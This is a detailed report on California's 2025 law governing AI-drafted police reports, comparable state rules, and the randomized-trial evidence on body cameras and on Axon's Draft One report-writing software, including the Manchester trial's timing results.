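On October 10, 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 524, which took effect on January 1, 2026 as Penal Code section 13663. The California Public Defenders Association sponsored the bill. The state's police chiefs' association and the Peace Officers Research Association of California (PORAC), which represents rank-and-file officers, opposed it. The bill's author, Senator Jesse Arreguín, said that AI was saving officers time but that errors in a report could deprive someone of their freedom, according to his office's *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*. The account below follows the enacted text in *California SB 524*, from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

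The disclosure clause requires each agency to adopt a policy that AI-assisted reports name every AI program used and state, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." An earlier version of the bill required this notice on every page. The final law also allows it "within the body of the text", so one clear sentence in the narrative appears to be enough. The wording is the same whether the software wrote nine-tenths of the narrative or one paragraph. A lawyer reading Ruiz's report would learn that Draft One was used, but not whether it wrote the sentence about Hale's denial.

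PORAC argued that the notice would make readers think less of a report even when AI had only corrected the grammar, and that defence lawyers would exploit it. The grammar example is weak, because the law's definition covers only software that drafts narratives from camera recordings or from an officer's dictation. The worry about defence lawyers is better founded, but the sponsors wanted the notice to give lawyers a reason to question reports.

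The signature clause requires the officer to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts "are true and correct". Axon's standard acknowledgement requires the officer to vouch only that the report accurately represents "my recollection". The difference matters when the officer's memory and the draft agree but are both wrong. But a signature cannot make an officer notice an omission. Ruiz could honestly sign a narrative that left out Hale's six seconds of silence, because every sentence in it might be true.

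The law also requires the agency to keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. It defines a first draft as the initial document or narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". Anyone with access to both texts can see what the officer changed. The draft could also show that a false detail came from the software, which addresses Clark's objection in King County. PORAC objected to the cost of storing drafts and feared that managers would treat a misplaced one as misconduct, though an officer accused of lying might consider the storage worth the cost.

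Requiring agencies to keep only the first draft leaves a gap. Suppose Ruiz generates a draft, discards it, adds notes about the smell and the door, and generates another. The agency must keep the discarded draft, but the law does not clearly require it to keep the second, which Ruiz edited and signed. Connecticut's public defenders avoided this problem in their own proposed bill, which would require keeping every draft.

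The sponsors told legislators that agencies could meet all these requirements by adjusting Draft One's settings. They were wrong about saving the first draft, which an Axon product manager had said the company deliberately did not store. When the governor signed the bill, EFF pointed out that either Axon would have to change the product, officers would have to save the drafts themselves, or departments would have to stop using Draft One.

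Under the same part of the law, only the official report counts as the officer's statement, not the AI draft. Without this rule, a defence lawyer might present the draft as Ruiz's earlier account and ask why it had changed. The rule protects officers who correct the software's mistakes, which the law is meant to encourage. It probably does not stop a lawyer from asking why Ruiz left a mistaken sentence in the report.

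The audit trail must identify the person who used AI to create the report and any video or audio footage that went into it. According to the committee's analysis, an earlier version of the text also required the name of anyone who changed the report. The enacted law does not, so an agency need not record that a supervisor rewrote a paragraph. An earlier version also required the software to keep the audit trail, but the final one gives that duty to the agency, which must therefore find out what a vendor logs before buying.

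The limits on vendors came from the privacy committee. Its staff noted that California's camera statute bars unauthorised access to footage but does not stop an agency from authorising a company to use it for other purposes, such as training facial recognition. SB 524 therefore prohibits vendors from sharing, selling or otherwise using an agency's information except for the agency's purposes or under a court order. The final text also lets vendors access the data for "troubleshooting, bias mitigation, accuracy improvement, or system refinement", a permission that was not in the amendment the committee published. "System refinement" could be read to cover training a new model on an agency's recordings. An agency that does not want this should rule it out in the contract.

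The definition may not cover some uses of AI. An officer who typed notes into a public chatbot, much as the Seattle sergeant allegedly did, would be using neither a camera-based drafting system nor one that analyses dictation. Axon's Form One may also fall outside the definition, which refers to narratives. Agencies can cover both uses in their own policies.

California's drafting law sets no penalty. It does not make an unlabelled report inadmissible or create an inspector to check whether agencies have kept their drafts. In practice, defence lawyers will do most of the enforcing, when they ask for a draft and the agency cannot produce it. Colorado's camera law gives courts a remedy for missing footage, but California's law has no similar provision for missing drafts.

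Departments reacted differently to the new rules. Fresno, a Draft One user, was among those in the state that had to prepare for them, KVPR (2025) reported. San Diego's police banned the use of generative AI to draft reports starting March 23, 2026, partly because of the law, according to the law firm Vista Criminal Law. The law's author presented it as leaving police free to use AI, but a department may still decide because of such a rule that the tool is not worth the trouble.

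### Utah, and the states that have not followed

Utah passed Senate Bill 180 in 2025, before California passed its law. According to EFF, the Utah law requires a disclaimer on reports that contain AI-generated content and requires officers to certify that they have checked the report for accuracy. EFF expected many more states to follow in 2026. At the end of June, Stateline still counted "at least two" states with laws on AI report writing, California and Utah, and found no consistent national framework. Connecticut's legislators discussed the subject in 2026 but advanced no bill, according to the Connecticut Division of Criminal Justice's *Chief State's Attorney's Community Engagement Board Gets Updates* (2026). Mahony reports that the moratorium had made the public defenders' proposal moot and that the state's police training council was to study the issue instead.

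| | Utah SB 180 (2025) | California SB 524 (2025) | Connecticut public defenders' proposal (2026, not enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to readers | Disclaimer that the report contains AI content | Fixed sentence and the name of each program | Clear label |
| Officer's duty | Certify a check for accuracy | Sign that the facts are true and correct | Review, sign and attest to every page |
| Drafts | No duty to keep them | Keep the first | Keep all |
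| Vendors | No limits | No sharing, sale or other use, with exceptions | Limits on selling reports |

Utah's disclaimer rule is easy to follow and check, since anyone holding the report can see whether the disclaimer is there. It is less useful for finding out what the software got wrong. Any officer who read the draft would have noticed the frog in the Heber City report. A plausible error, such as a denial attributed to the wrong person, would survive a quick check, and without a stored draft nobody could later trace it to the software.

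General AI laws don't cover how police should handle drafts of their reports. *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (Felix, Kanewske and Elliott, 2026) compares laws in California, Texas, Colorado and Utah for police leaders. The Utah statute it examines is a broader one about telling people when they are dealing with AI, and Texas also requires agencies to give such notice. Colorado's law covers systems that make or strongly influence important decisions. Of the four, only California's law sets out what an agency must do with the draft of a police report.

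The three researchers work for CNA, a nonprofit research organisation that helped the Justice Department review camera policies. Their checklist asks a department to name someone responsible for AI compliance, write audits into vendor contracts, assess each system before and after deployment, and list the uses it will never allow. As with the camera grants, a department could meet most of these requirements and still let officers draft murder reports with AI without telling anyone.

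Civil liberties groups are more specific but disagree about whether police should use the tool at all. The ACLU opposes it in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024). EFF backed SB 524 as a first step but left open the option of a ban. The Berkeley Criminal Law & Justice Center wants its city council to adopt rules under the city's surveillance technology ordinance if further research favours the technology. The rules would require a notice on every AI-assisted report and require officers to review the drafts. Because the council would make the policy, the police could not drop the notice by changing a setting.

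### Department, prosecutor or legislature

The case for leaving the rules to departments is that they know the work and can correct a mistake quickly. If Ruiz's colleagues keep finding that the software confuses speakers in domestic disputes, their chief can exclude such calls the same afternoon, while a legislature would need a session to do it. A small-town department with eight officers also has different problems from Fresno's. But a department that writes its own rules also benefits from the time saved and bears the embarrassment of a labelled report. Lafayette and Fort Collins were free to decide and removed the notice.

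Prosecutors have less reason to favour the software, because its errors can lose them cases. They can also act fast. Clark's memo reached every police chief in the area at once, with no vote or hearing, and departments had to listen because they need prosecutors to take their cases. But prosecutors have little influence over reports that don't lead to charges, including those that insurers use or that investigators consult in a complaint against an officer. Prosecutors also aren't neutral about disclosure. Griffin's reasons concerned accuracy, but an office that disliked handing drafts to the defence could write rules to avoid creating them. A prosecutor's successor can also cancel a memo without a vote or hearing.

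Only a legislature can bind every police department in a state and the vendors that supply them. A single department has little power to make Axon store drafts that its product was designed not to keep, while a state the size of California has much more. A statute also gives defendants the same protection in every county. But passing one involves compromise, and SB 524 lost its requirement to record who edited a report and gained an exception for "system refinement". Until a state legislates, its departments follow whatever rules they already have. *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (News From The States, 2026) reports that officers in New Jersey towns from Mount Holly to Eastampton already rely on AI to draft incident reports, while other agencies are waiting for regulation and evidence.

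States, prosecutors and police departments can all make rules for AI reports if each covers what it is best placed to enforce. A state can require notices, stored drafts and limits on vendors, since these should not vary from town to town. A prosecutor can decide which kinds of case are too serious for AI drafting, and change that list as evidence arrives. A department can choose the product, train its officers and set stricter limits. In Michigan, a small but growing number of police departments had turned to AI by September 2026, according to *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026). The policy that Wayne County's prosecutor is writing will therefore have to fit around tools some departments already use.

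Police groups also object to the timing. PORAC warned that SB 524 "risks confusing innovation with misconduct". A broader form of the argument is that a statute discourages companies from improving their product by fixing requirements around it when it may look very different in two years.

Parts of SB 524 could become outdated. If software wrote the narrative continuously while the officer was still at the scene, there might be no obvious "first draft" to keep. If nearly every report came to involve AI, readers would learn little from a notice on each one. But the duties to sign for the facts, to log who used the tool and to keep vendors from selling the data don't depend on how the software works, and better transcription would make them easier to meet. Legislatures can also revise their rules, as Illinois did in 2021 when it amended its 2015 camera act. A clause requiring a review after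 three years would address most of the risk.

Delay would also let agencies accept products and terms that a later rule would have to work around. Rialto's contract runs for nine years and the Connecticut State Police's for ten. Griffin drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact, that the technology "is still in flux", and stopped its use while others studied it. The moratorium avoids harm from early errors, but it also keeps police from learning much about how the tool performs in real cases. Neither the Division of Criminal Justice's account of the moratorium nor Mahony's mentions a date or an error rate that would end it.

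## Testing cameras in randomized trials

Body cameras spread without a pause like Connecticut's, but researchers tested them far more than they usually test police equipment. Number-plate readers also spread quickly, in the early 2000s, but only a handful of studies looked at whether they prevented crime. Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research on body cameras for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes systematic reviews of social programmes. Their review, *Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, found 30 controlled studies finished by September 2019. Twenty were randomized trials, in which chance decided who wore a camera or when.

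Random assignment matters because officers who want a camera may differ from officers who don't. Police in Mesa, Arizona, gave cameras to a mix of volunteers and officers ordered to take part, and researchers picked a comparison group of similar race, gender and age. The officers with cameras reported about half as many frisks and street interviews as the comparison group. The cameras may have made them more careful, or more careful officers may have volunteered. Three randomized trials that counted the same activity found practically no difference. Arrests were 13.5% lower with cameras in non-randomized studies and 2.4% higher in randomized trials, though that increase was too small to distinguish from zero.

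The best-known randomized trials varied a great deal in size, and in what chance decided.

| Trial | Study period | What chance decided | Officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rialto, California | Feb 2012 – Feb 2013 | Which shifts had cameras | 54 |
| Ten trials led by Barak Ariel | Not reported | Which shifts had cameras | 2,122 |
| Las Vegas | Mar 2011 – Sep 2015 | Which volunteers had cameras | 416 |
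| London | May 2014 – Apr 2015 | Which teams had cameras | 2,060 |
| Milwaukee | Jun 2015 – Dec 2016 | Which officers had cameras | 504 |
| Boston | Sep 2015 – Aug 2017 | Which officers had cameras | 281 |
| Washington, D.C. | Jun 2015 – Dec 2016 | Which officers had cameras | 2,224 |

### Rialto and its 25 incidents

The Rialto trial, most often credited with starting the wave of camera purchases, was one of the smallest. The city has about 100,000 residents, and its police department had 54 front-line officers. Barak Ariel, a criminologist at the University of Cambridge, ran the trial with two colleagues for a year starting February 13, 2012, using cameras from Taser.

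Randomly assigning officers would have put 27 in each group, enough to detect only a very large effect, so the researchers randomized shifts instead. Each week had 19 shifts with about ten officers on each, and the same officer could wear a camera one day and not the next. Over the year, 489 shifts had cameras and 499 did not. On camera shifts, officers had to record every encounter, except those involving police informants or sexual assaults of minors, and tell people they were being recorded.

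The researchers counted shifts in which an officer used pepper spray, a baton, a Taser or other force beyond a basic hold. There were 8 such incidents on camera shifts and 17 on the others, so force was about half as common with cameras. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from 79% less force to 10% more, so by that calculation chance alone could have produced the gap. A second calculation, of force per 1,000 contacts with the public, gave a statistically significant result, meaning one that chance would seldom produce if cameras had no effect. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department clearinghouse for research on crime programmes, describes the difference simply as statistically significant. Both calculations use the same 25 incidents. If three of the 17 on shifts without cameras had happened on camera shifts, the count would have been 11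 against 14.

The more famous result was an 88% drop in complaints, from 24 in the year before the trial to 3 during it. But that compares one year with another. Of the three complaints made during the trial, two came from camera shifts and one from shifts without cameras, so the randomized comparison showed no benefit. Complaints had also fallen from 51 to 24 in the year before anyone wore a camera, and a small department's numbers can swing that much for many reasons.

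Ariel's team suggested that the pattern came from spillover, which happens when a tool also affects people in the comparison group, hiding part of its effect. Officers who got used to behaving well on camera might have kept it up on shifts without one, so that force fell on both kinds of shift. That would also explain why recorded force dropped from 67 incidents to 25 across the whole department. The trial could not test this idea, though, because every officer worked both kinds of shift, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Other changes in Rialto in 2012 could have produced the same results.

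The researchers also made what they called a crude estimate that the cameras' benefits were about four times their costs. If most of the benefit came from the fall in complaints, the estimate relies on an effect of cameras that the randomized comparison did not support.

### Ten more trials, and officers who chose when to record

Ariel repeated the Rialto design on a larger scale. RAND's *Investigating the Effects of Body-worn Police Cameras* describes ten trials with eight police forces in Britain and the United States, covering more than two million residents. *Wearing body cameras increases assaults against officers* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) reports that assaults on officers were 15% higher on camera shifts and that police use of force did not fall overall.

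RAND offers two explanations for the increase in reported assaults on officers. Officers may have felt more able to report an assault once they had it on film, in which case the actual number of assaults did not rise. Or wearing a camera may have made officers less assertive, so that more people assaulted them. The trials could not distinguish between these explanations because the researchers knew of an assault only if an officer reported it.

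The average for force hid wide differences between sites, and the researchers suspected that these arose because officers controlled when their cameras recorded. All the sites had agreed that officers would start recording every encounter as soon as they got out of the car and tell people that the camera was on, but some commanders let officers decide. *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) used camera data to sort the sites by how well they followed the rules. A shift assigned no cameras broke the rules if it produced a minute or more of footage, and a shift assigned cameras broke them if it produced none.

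- At three sites, officers followed the rules on both kinds of shift. The rate of force was 37% lower on camera shifts.
- At three sites, officers left their cameras off on control shifts but chose when to use them on camera shifts. The rate of force was 71% higher on camera shifts.
- At four sites, officers ignored the rules on both kinds of shift, and there was no difference.

Suppose Officer Ruiz, from the invented call to Hale and Cole's flat, turns on the camera in the hallway and says so at the door, while Cole is still calm. If Ruiz waits until Cole begins to shout, Cole may take the announcement as a threat. Ariel and colleagues recommended turning cameras on and announcing them early. Many departments already had such a rule on paper, so the finding mostly strengthened the case for enforcing it.

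The finding is weaker than the percentages make it look. The team planned the analysis in advance and randomly assigned cameras to shifts at each site, but it did not randomly assign which forces let their officers choose. A force that makes officers obey a camera rule may also supervise them closely in other ways. With only three sites in each group, one unusual force could also change the result.

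Another problem is that the team counted uses of force per arrest, to allow for police forces of different sizes. If officers with cameras made fewer arrests but used force just as often, the rate would go up. The researchers in Washington counted incidents per officer to avoid this.

### What the Washington trial rules out

The largest trial was in Washington. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, by Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, describes how the city's police and a team of scientists in the mayor's administration built the trial into the rollout of the cameras. Most patrol and station officers up to the rank of sergeant had to take part. In most districts, the researchers paired officers with similar backgrounds and past records and randomly gave a camera to one officer in each pair. The trial gave cameras to 1,189 officers and left 1,035 without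 them. Two districts started in June 2015 and the other five between March and May 2016.

The team published its analysis plan before seeing any results, and two groups of statisticians analyzed the data separately. The team also checked that officers had followed instructions, and found that those with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for those without.

The main comparison covers 1,922 officers in the seven police districts over 212 days. The table below uses the rates and standard errors in the trial's *Supplementary Materials* (2019). The percentages are approximate because they are calculated as if the rate for officers without cameras were exact.

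| Outcome, per 1,000 officers a year | Without cameras | Difference with cameras | 95% interval, as a share of the rate without cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| All use of force | 807 | +74 | −12% to +30% |
| Serious use of force | 36 | +14 | −38% to +114% |
| Complaints | 280 | +57 | −9% to +49% |
| Complaints closed for lack of facts | 48 | −8 | −73% to +40% |
| Arrests for disorderly conduct | 1,417 | −128 | −47% to +29% |
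| Guilty verdicts at trial | 40 | +14 | −65% to +133% |

The interval in the first row is based on a best estimate of 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers a year, with a standard error of 87. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 171, either side of the estimate, so it runs from 97 fewer to 244 more. Against a base of 807, that is anything from a 12% fall to a 30% rise.

A fall of half, as in Rialto, lies far outside that range for Washington. A fall of 10% remains possible, and in a department with 1,000 officers it would mean about 80 fewer uses of force each year, which many residents would think worth paying for. When the researchers adjusted for each officer's past record and background, the interval moved up to between a 4% fall and a 37% rise, which leaves less room for even a modest benefit.

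The trial provides much less evidence about serious force, such as shootings, neck restraints and blows that broke a bone. The officers without cameras recorded only about 20 such incidents during the 212 days. With so few incidents, the researchers could have missed a one-third drop or a doubling. Most of the public cares more about these incidents than any others, but even a trial of 2,224 officers was too small to study them.

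The court results are just as imprecise. Yokum and colleagues could track only the original arrest charges. If prosecutors reduced a felony to a misdemeanour, the data showed the felony as not prosecuted and left out the new charge. The researchers treated these results as a preliminary look at whether footage helps as evidence, and the results don't prove that it doesn't help.

### Why Rialto and Washington could differ

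The Rialto and Washington results contradict each other less than the headlines about them did. Rialto's interval for the effect on force ran from a 79% fall to a 10% rise, and Washington's from a 12% fall to a 30% rise, so a true effect anywhere between a 12% fall and a 10% rise would fit both. The officers without cameras in Washington recorded roughly 400 uses of force during the comparison period, while the whole Rialto trial had 25. Small trials of rare events often produce large effects by chance that larger trials fail to reproduce, which is probably the main reason the two results differ.

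Spillover between officers could have hidden some of the cameras' effect in Washington. Officers there kept the same assignment throughout, but they still worked together, and an officer without a camera may behave differently when a colleague's camera is filming. About a third of calls brought only officers with cameras, a third only officers without them, and a third a mix. But if cameras had improved everyone's behaviour, force and complaints should have fallen in both groups once the cameras arrived, and the researchers found no such change in either. Spillover also doesn't explain why the gap between policing with and without cameras was larger in Rialto, because it should have been worse there, where every officer switched back and forth.

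Lum and colleagues judged spillover likely in 24 of their 30 studies, either because the same officers worked with and without cameras or because officers from both groups went to more than a quarter of incidents together. Use of force fell by about 7% on average both in these studies and in the four others that measured it. Four studies are too few to be sure, but the similar results give no sign that spillover is hiding a large benefit.

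Some researchers see spillover as a benefit. Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016) use the phrase *Contagious Accountability* for the idea that one officer's camera can improve the conduct of a whole force. If so, a department might need fewer cameras than officers. But a trial within a single department can't distinguish contagion from no effect, since the two groups end up looking alike either way. Researchers can reduce the problem by assigning cameras by area. *Do body-worn cameras improve community perceptions of the police?* (Braga, MacDonald and Barao, 2021) compared New York precincts with and without cameras, but it measured residents' opinions through telephone surveys, not officers' use of force.

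The criminologist Michael White has argued that troubled departments have more to gain from cameras than well-run ones with good training and supervision. Rialto recorded 67 uses of force in the year before its trial, about 1.2 per front-line officer, compared with 0.8 per officer in Washington. The comparison is loose because the two departments defined force differently, but it fits White's argument.

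Lum and colleagues looked separately at five American agencies, including Las Vegas and Milwaukee, that had faced an outside review or a major incident in the two years before they adopted cameras. Complaints fell by 38% on average at these five and by 10% elsewhere, a difference that chance could just about explain. Use of force also fell more at the five, by 13% against 6%, but the confidence intervals were very wide. A department with a bad record might reasonably hope for more from cameras than Washington got. But such a department is usually also changing its training, leadership or rules at the same time, so it could not be sure the cameras caused any improvement.

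Washington's residents often film the police on their phones, and the city has many fixed cameras. Officers who already expect to be filmed might not change their behavior when they wear a body camera. Yokum and colleagues examined police use of force at night, when they expected fewer phones and bystanders, and again found no effect, but they had not planned this check in advance.

Washington is also the best test so far of Ariel's theory about discretion. Its officers had to start recording as soon as a call came in, and on 98% of days in 2016 the department had at least one video for each call that an officer with a camera attended. If the theory is right, force should have fallen by something like 37% in a department that strict, but it did not fall. This result, from 1,922 officers in one city under a clear rule, is better evidence than three sites that happened to comply, although one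 could object that Ariel's rules also made officers announce the camera, or that some Washington officers started recording late.

### What the studies show together

Combining studies helps with rare events, since many small trials together can reveal an effect that no single trial could. Lum and colleagues converted each result into a percentage change relative to officers without cameras and gave more weight to more precise studies. These are their averages for the six outcomes researchers measured most often.

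| Outcome | Studies | Average change with cameras | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of force | 26 | −6.8% | −19.5% to +7.9% |
| Complaints | 22 | −16.6% | −30.0% to −0.7% |
| Assaults on officers, injuries or resistance | 15 | +15.9% | −4.9% to +41.3% |
| Arrests | 13 | −3.9% | −12.7% to +5.8% |
| Activity that officers started themselves | 8 | +3.8% | −5.2% to +13.5% |
| Calls to which the police sent officers | 6 | +2.6% | −3.0% to +8.6% |

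Only the fall in complaints is statistically significant, and barely so. When Lum and colleagues adjusted for unfavourable studies that might have gone unpublished, the fall shrank to 13.8%. *Research on body-worn cameras* (Lum, Stoltz and colleagues, 2019), an earlier and broader review of 70 studies, likewise found no consistent effect on most of the behaviour researchers had measured.

Complaints can fall for several reasons. Officers with cameras may be politer, or the people they stop may be. Someone planning to make up a complaint may drop it after a sergeant mentions the video. Someone with a real grievance may keep quiet for fear of looking bad on the recording. A city would welcome all of these except the last, but each lowers the count. The trials counted complaints, and researchers seldom asked people who made none why they hadn't complained.

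The Washington trial's result for complaints also differs from the average. Its interval includes falls of up to 9%, so it excludes the average fall of 16.6%. Both results could be right if cameras reduce complaints in some places but not in others. People in Washington could complain to either the police department or an independent civilian office, which may have made complaining easier there than elsewhere.

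The effect of cameras on force varied far more between studies than chance would explain. Cameras may therefore reduce force in some departments and increase it in others, and the 7% average may not describe any of them. To look for the cause, Lum and colleagues compared studies by how much choice officers had about recording. Force was 16% lower with cameras in the 12 studies where officers had little or no choice, and 22% higher in the eight where they had a lot. Neither figure is statistically significant alone, but the trend from less choice to more choice is.

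This is mostly not independent support for Ariel's theory, because his ten sites supply ten of the 26 estimates of force in the review. When Lum and colleagues left those sites out of the overall average, the fall in force grew to 12.8%, still not significant, and the rise in assaults and resistance grew to 34%, on the edge of significance. The larger rise counts against the idea that the assaults were due to something peculiar to Ariel's sites, but it rests on only five studies, and the same doubts about reporting apply.

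Almost every trial has the same weakness, which is that departments count force from officers' own reports. An officer who knows that a camera recorded a shove has a reason to report it, while an officer without a camera may not. Cameras could therefore have reduced actual force while the official count stayed the same. Lum and colleagues thought this bias probable in every study that measured force. Yokum and colleagues doubted that it hid much of a reduction in Washington, because they found it implausible that cameras would cut unreported force a lot and reported force hardly at all. Nobody could check, because there was no footage from officers without cameras to compare with their reports.

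Evidence from outside the United States and Britain is thin. Lum and colleagues could place only one study elsewhere, in Uruguay. It involved 208 officers and compared areas rather than randomizing. Only the officers with cameras read people a set script, so the study couldn't show whether the camera or the script made the difference. A department considering the programme would need to know which, because a script costs almost nothing.

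### What the trials seldom measured

Lum and colleagues sorted the outcomes measured in the 30 studies into 12 kinds. Besides the six in the table, these were traffic stops, frisks, minor citations, response times, time spent at the scene and the number of incident reports. Police databases already track all of them, which made the trials cheap. It also meant that researchers measured what departments recorded, which was not always what people had hoped cameras would change.

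For anyone deciding about AI drafting, the most important gap in the evidence is whether reports are accurate. Three studies counted the incident reports officers filed and found no reliable change in the number, but none of the 12 outcomes measured whether the reports were true. A camera trial would have struggled to measure this, because the natural way to check a report is against the footage, and only half of the officers had any. Ariel's team had the same problem in Rialto when they wanted to know whether the officer or the suspect had started each fight. They had film of the fights on camera shifts but only the officer's word for the rest.

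A trial of drafting software can avoid this problem. If all the officers wear cameras and only some are randomly assigned the software, researchers can compare every report with its recording, whether the officer or the software wrote the first draft.

The trials gave little more attention to case outcomes. Washington's limited court data are one exception. *Looking for evidence*, by Linos, Reinhard and colleagues, describes another, a large trial in one British force that examined criminal justice outcomes as well as police behaviour. Case outcomes take a long time to measure. A case that begins with an arrest in the last month of a trial may not end for a year or more, and by then the comparison group may have cameras too.

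The trials also did not cover the release of footage or whether it led to discipline. Lum and colleagues concluded that the research had not tested whether cameras strengthen accountability, which was why protesters had wanted them. Even if cameras change nobody's behaviour on the street, footage could help convict an officer who fabricates evidence, as happened in Baltimore. A trial that counts incidents per 1,000 officers would not measure that effect.

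Researchers therefore have better evidence on some of the reasons departments gave for buying cameras than on others. The trials do not show that cameras made officers safer, and recorded assaults rose, if anything. The trials suggest that cameras reduced the number of complaints, but this result is hard to interpret. Almost nobody tested whether cameras produced better evidence. Researchers studied the use of force most, though only a minority of departments had bought cameras to reduce it.

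### Whether departments waited for the results

Police departments began buying cameras before there was much research on them. The Rialto trial ended in February 2013, but the journal article did not appear until 2015, after the first wave of buying had begun. A review that Ariel and colleagues cite counted only 12 finished studies of cameras in 2015, with about 30 more under way. That same year, a national survey found that 95% of large police departments had cameras or intended to get them.

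Evidence did influence these decisions, but it came from a single trial of 54 officers, and mostly from the trial's least reliable result. That result was a fall of nearly 90% in complaints from one year to another. The randomized comparison found two complaints in one group and one in the other, a difference too small for a police chief to present to a city council as evidence.

A Washington law required all police officers to have cameras by the end of 2016, before the results of the city's trial were available. The researchers ended the experiment in mid-December so that the police had two weeks to equip the remaining officers. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock released their working paper, *Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras*, on October 20, 2017, ten months after the deadline. The Lab @ DC's *Randomized Controlled Trial of the Metropolitan Police Department Body-Worn Camera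 Program*, the city's own account, says openly that the city adopted cameras in the hope that they would improve policing, and then studied their effects.

The ten-site results appeared in May 2016, when nearly half of American law enforcement agencies were already using or testing cameras. The Campbell review came out in September 2020, four months after the second wave of camera buying began.

One can defend the departments for not waiting for the evidence, because protesters were asking for a record of what the police did, and a camera provides one whether or not it improves anyone's behavior. A city that had waited for the Campbell review would have gone six years after Ferguson without recordings, and would then have learned that the average effect on force was uncertain. The trials were more useful for deciding what to promise the public and how strictly to enforce the rule on recording,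 but the results came after departments had written their policies.

The rush to adopt cameras made the trials late, but the trials also depended on it. In 14 of the 30 studies, the agency introduced cameras at about the time of the study or specifically for it. A department that can't deliver every camera at once can compare officers who have cameras with those still waiting, as long as it chooses who goes first at random. Yokum and colleagues say that building the experiment into the delivery added little to Washington's costs. The city could do this only once, because no comparison group remained after every officer had a camera.

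Newer trials have had to look outside policing for people without cameras. *Body-worn cameras to prevent workplace aggression among ticket inspectors*, published in February 2026, describes a plan for a randomized trial with transport staff and notes that studies of prison staff and ambulance crews have typically not been randomized. Within policing, researchers have begun to run randomized trials of what departments do with the footage, including reviewing it with software, which three Arizona agencies started testing around 2024.

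In most departments considering AI drafting, officers still write every report themselves, so the departments can compare officers with and without the software, as Manchester did. A department that gives Draft One to the whole force on the first day can later only compare that year's reports with the previous year's, as Rialto did with its complaints.

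## Testing drafting tools for speed and accuracy

Draft One got a randomized trial much sooner than body cameras did. Axon launched the software in April 2024, and by May researchers were training officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, for the trial. By then, Axon could already advertise a testimonial from police in Fort Collins, Colorado, crediting Draft One with cutting report-writing time by 82%, according to Proof News.

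### What sellers and users claim

Fort Collins police reports took eight minutes on average with Draft One and 23 minutes without it, according to KQED's *How Artificial Intelligence Is Changing The Reports Police Write*. That is a cut of 65%, smaller than the city's other figure of 82%. Officers in Campbell, California, said the software had saved them about 50 hours in its first month. A sergeant in Heber City, Utah, put his own saving at six to eight hours a week, Techdirt reports. Axon's founder, Rick Smith, told shareholders in August 2024 that customers talked of freeing 20% to 25% of an officer's day.

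Kulkarni and colleagues also relied on officers' own estimates, which averaged 21.93 minutes saved per report with the team's system, or 41.81% of the usual time. This implies a report normally takes about 52 minutes. Averaging many guesses produced the two decimal places but didn't make the guesses more accurate.

Officers usually decide when to use the software, and that alone can make it appear to save time. Suppose Officer Ruiz drafts a noise complaint with Draft One in eight minutes, then types a burglary report, with its long list of stolen goods, in 40. Comparing the two would suggest that the software saved 32 minutes, even if Ruiz could have typed the noise complaint in eight minutes too. The Mesa camera study had a similar problem with its volunteers.

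### The Manchester trial

Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, ran the trial with colleagues including Lieutenant Matthew Barter of the Manchester police. *No man's hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Journal of Experimental Criminology*, reports the results. The team randomly picked 85 of the patrol officers willing to take part, gave Draft One to 42 and had the other 43 write reports as usual. The training was a 17-minute video that taught officers to describe aloud what they saw and to check every draft. The researchers registered their main analysis before collecting any data.

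The timings came from the records management system and ran from when an officer opened a new report until the officer sent it for review. Officers had to open the report before generating a draft, so the timings included drafting. They also included filling in the rest of the form and any time the officer was away on another call.

The 85 officers filed 755 reports. The table shows Adams and colleagues' five comparisons, with intervals calculated from their standard errors. A minus sign means officers with the software were faster.

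| Reports compared | Number | Time without the software | Difference with the software | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (the planned analysis) | 755 | 111 min | −30 min | −107 to +48 min |
| All, on a logarithmic scale | 755 | 43 min | −2% | −20% to +20% |
| All but the longest 5% | 717 | 47 min | +3 min | −4 to +10 min |
| Under four hours | 732 | 51 min | +2 min | −6 to +10 min |
| Under one hour | 496 | 30 min | +0.4 min | −3 to +4 min |

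In the planned analysis, officers with the software finished 29.7 minutes sooner on average, with a standard error of 39.6 minutes. The 95% confidence interval runs from 107 minutes saved to 48 minutes lost. Axon's figure of an 82% cut would save 91 of 111 minutes, which falls within that interval. On this analysis alone, the trial could not rule out either Axon's figure or a serious slowdown.

A few very long reports caused most of the uncertainty. Only 23 of the 755 took four hours or more, but leaving them out cuts the average time without the software from 111 minutes to 51. The averages imply that those 23 lasted roughly a day each. Officers probably opened them on one shift and submitted them on a later one, so the recorded times include hours when no one was working on them.

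The researchers planned the trial using past reports in Manchester, which had a standard deviation of 47 minutes. With that much variation, 351 reports per group would have been enough to detect a saving of ten minutes. The standard deviation in the trial was 519 minutes. Because the number of reports needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, detecting a ten-minute saving in the full data would have taken about 42,000 reports per group.

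The estimate is much more precise among reports that took under four hours. Officers with the software took 2.1 minutes longer on average, with a standard error of 4.2, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 minutes saved to 10 lost. The 15-minute saving that Fort Collins reported and the 22-minute saving that officers claimed in the study by Axon's engineers both fall outside that interval.

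But the researchers chose the four-hour limit after seeing the data, and it excludes reports based on writing time, which the software is supposed to change. If a complicated assault report takes five hours by hand and three with Draft One, the five-hour report drops out of the comparison, while the three-hour report stays in and raises the average for the officers with the software. The comparison could therefore miss a real saving on the longest reports. The one-hour limit is worse in this respect, because it discards a third of the reports.

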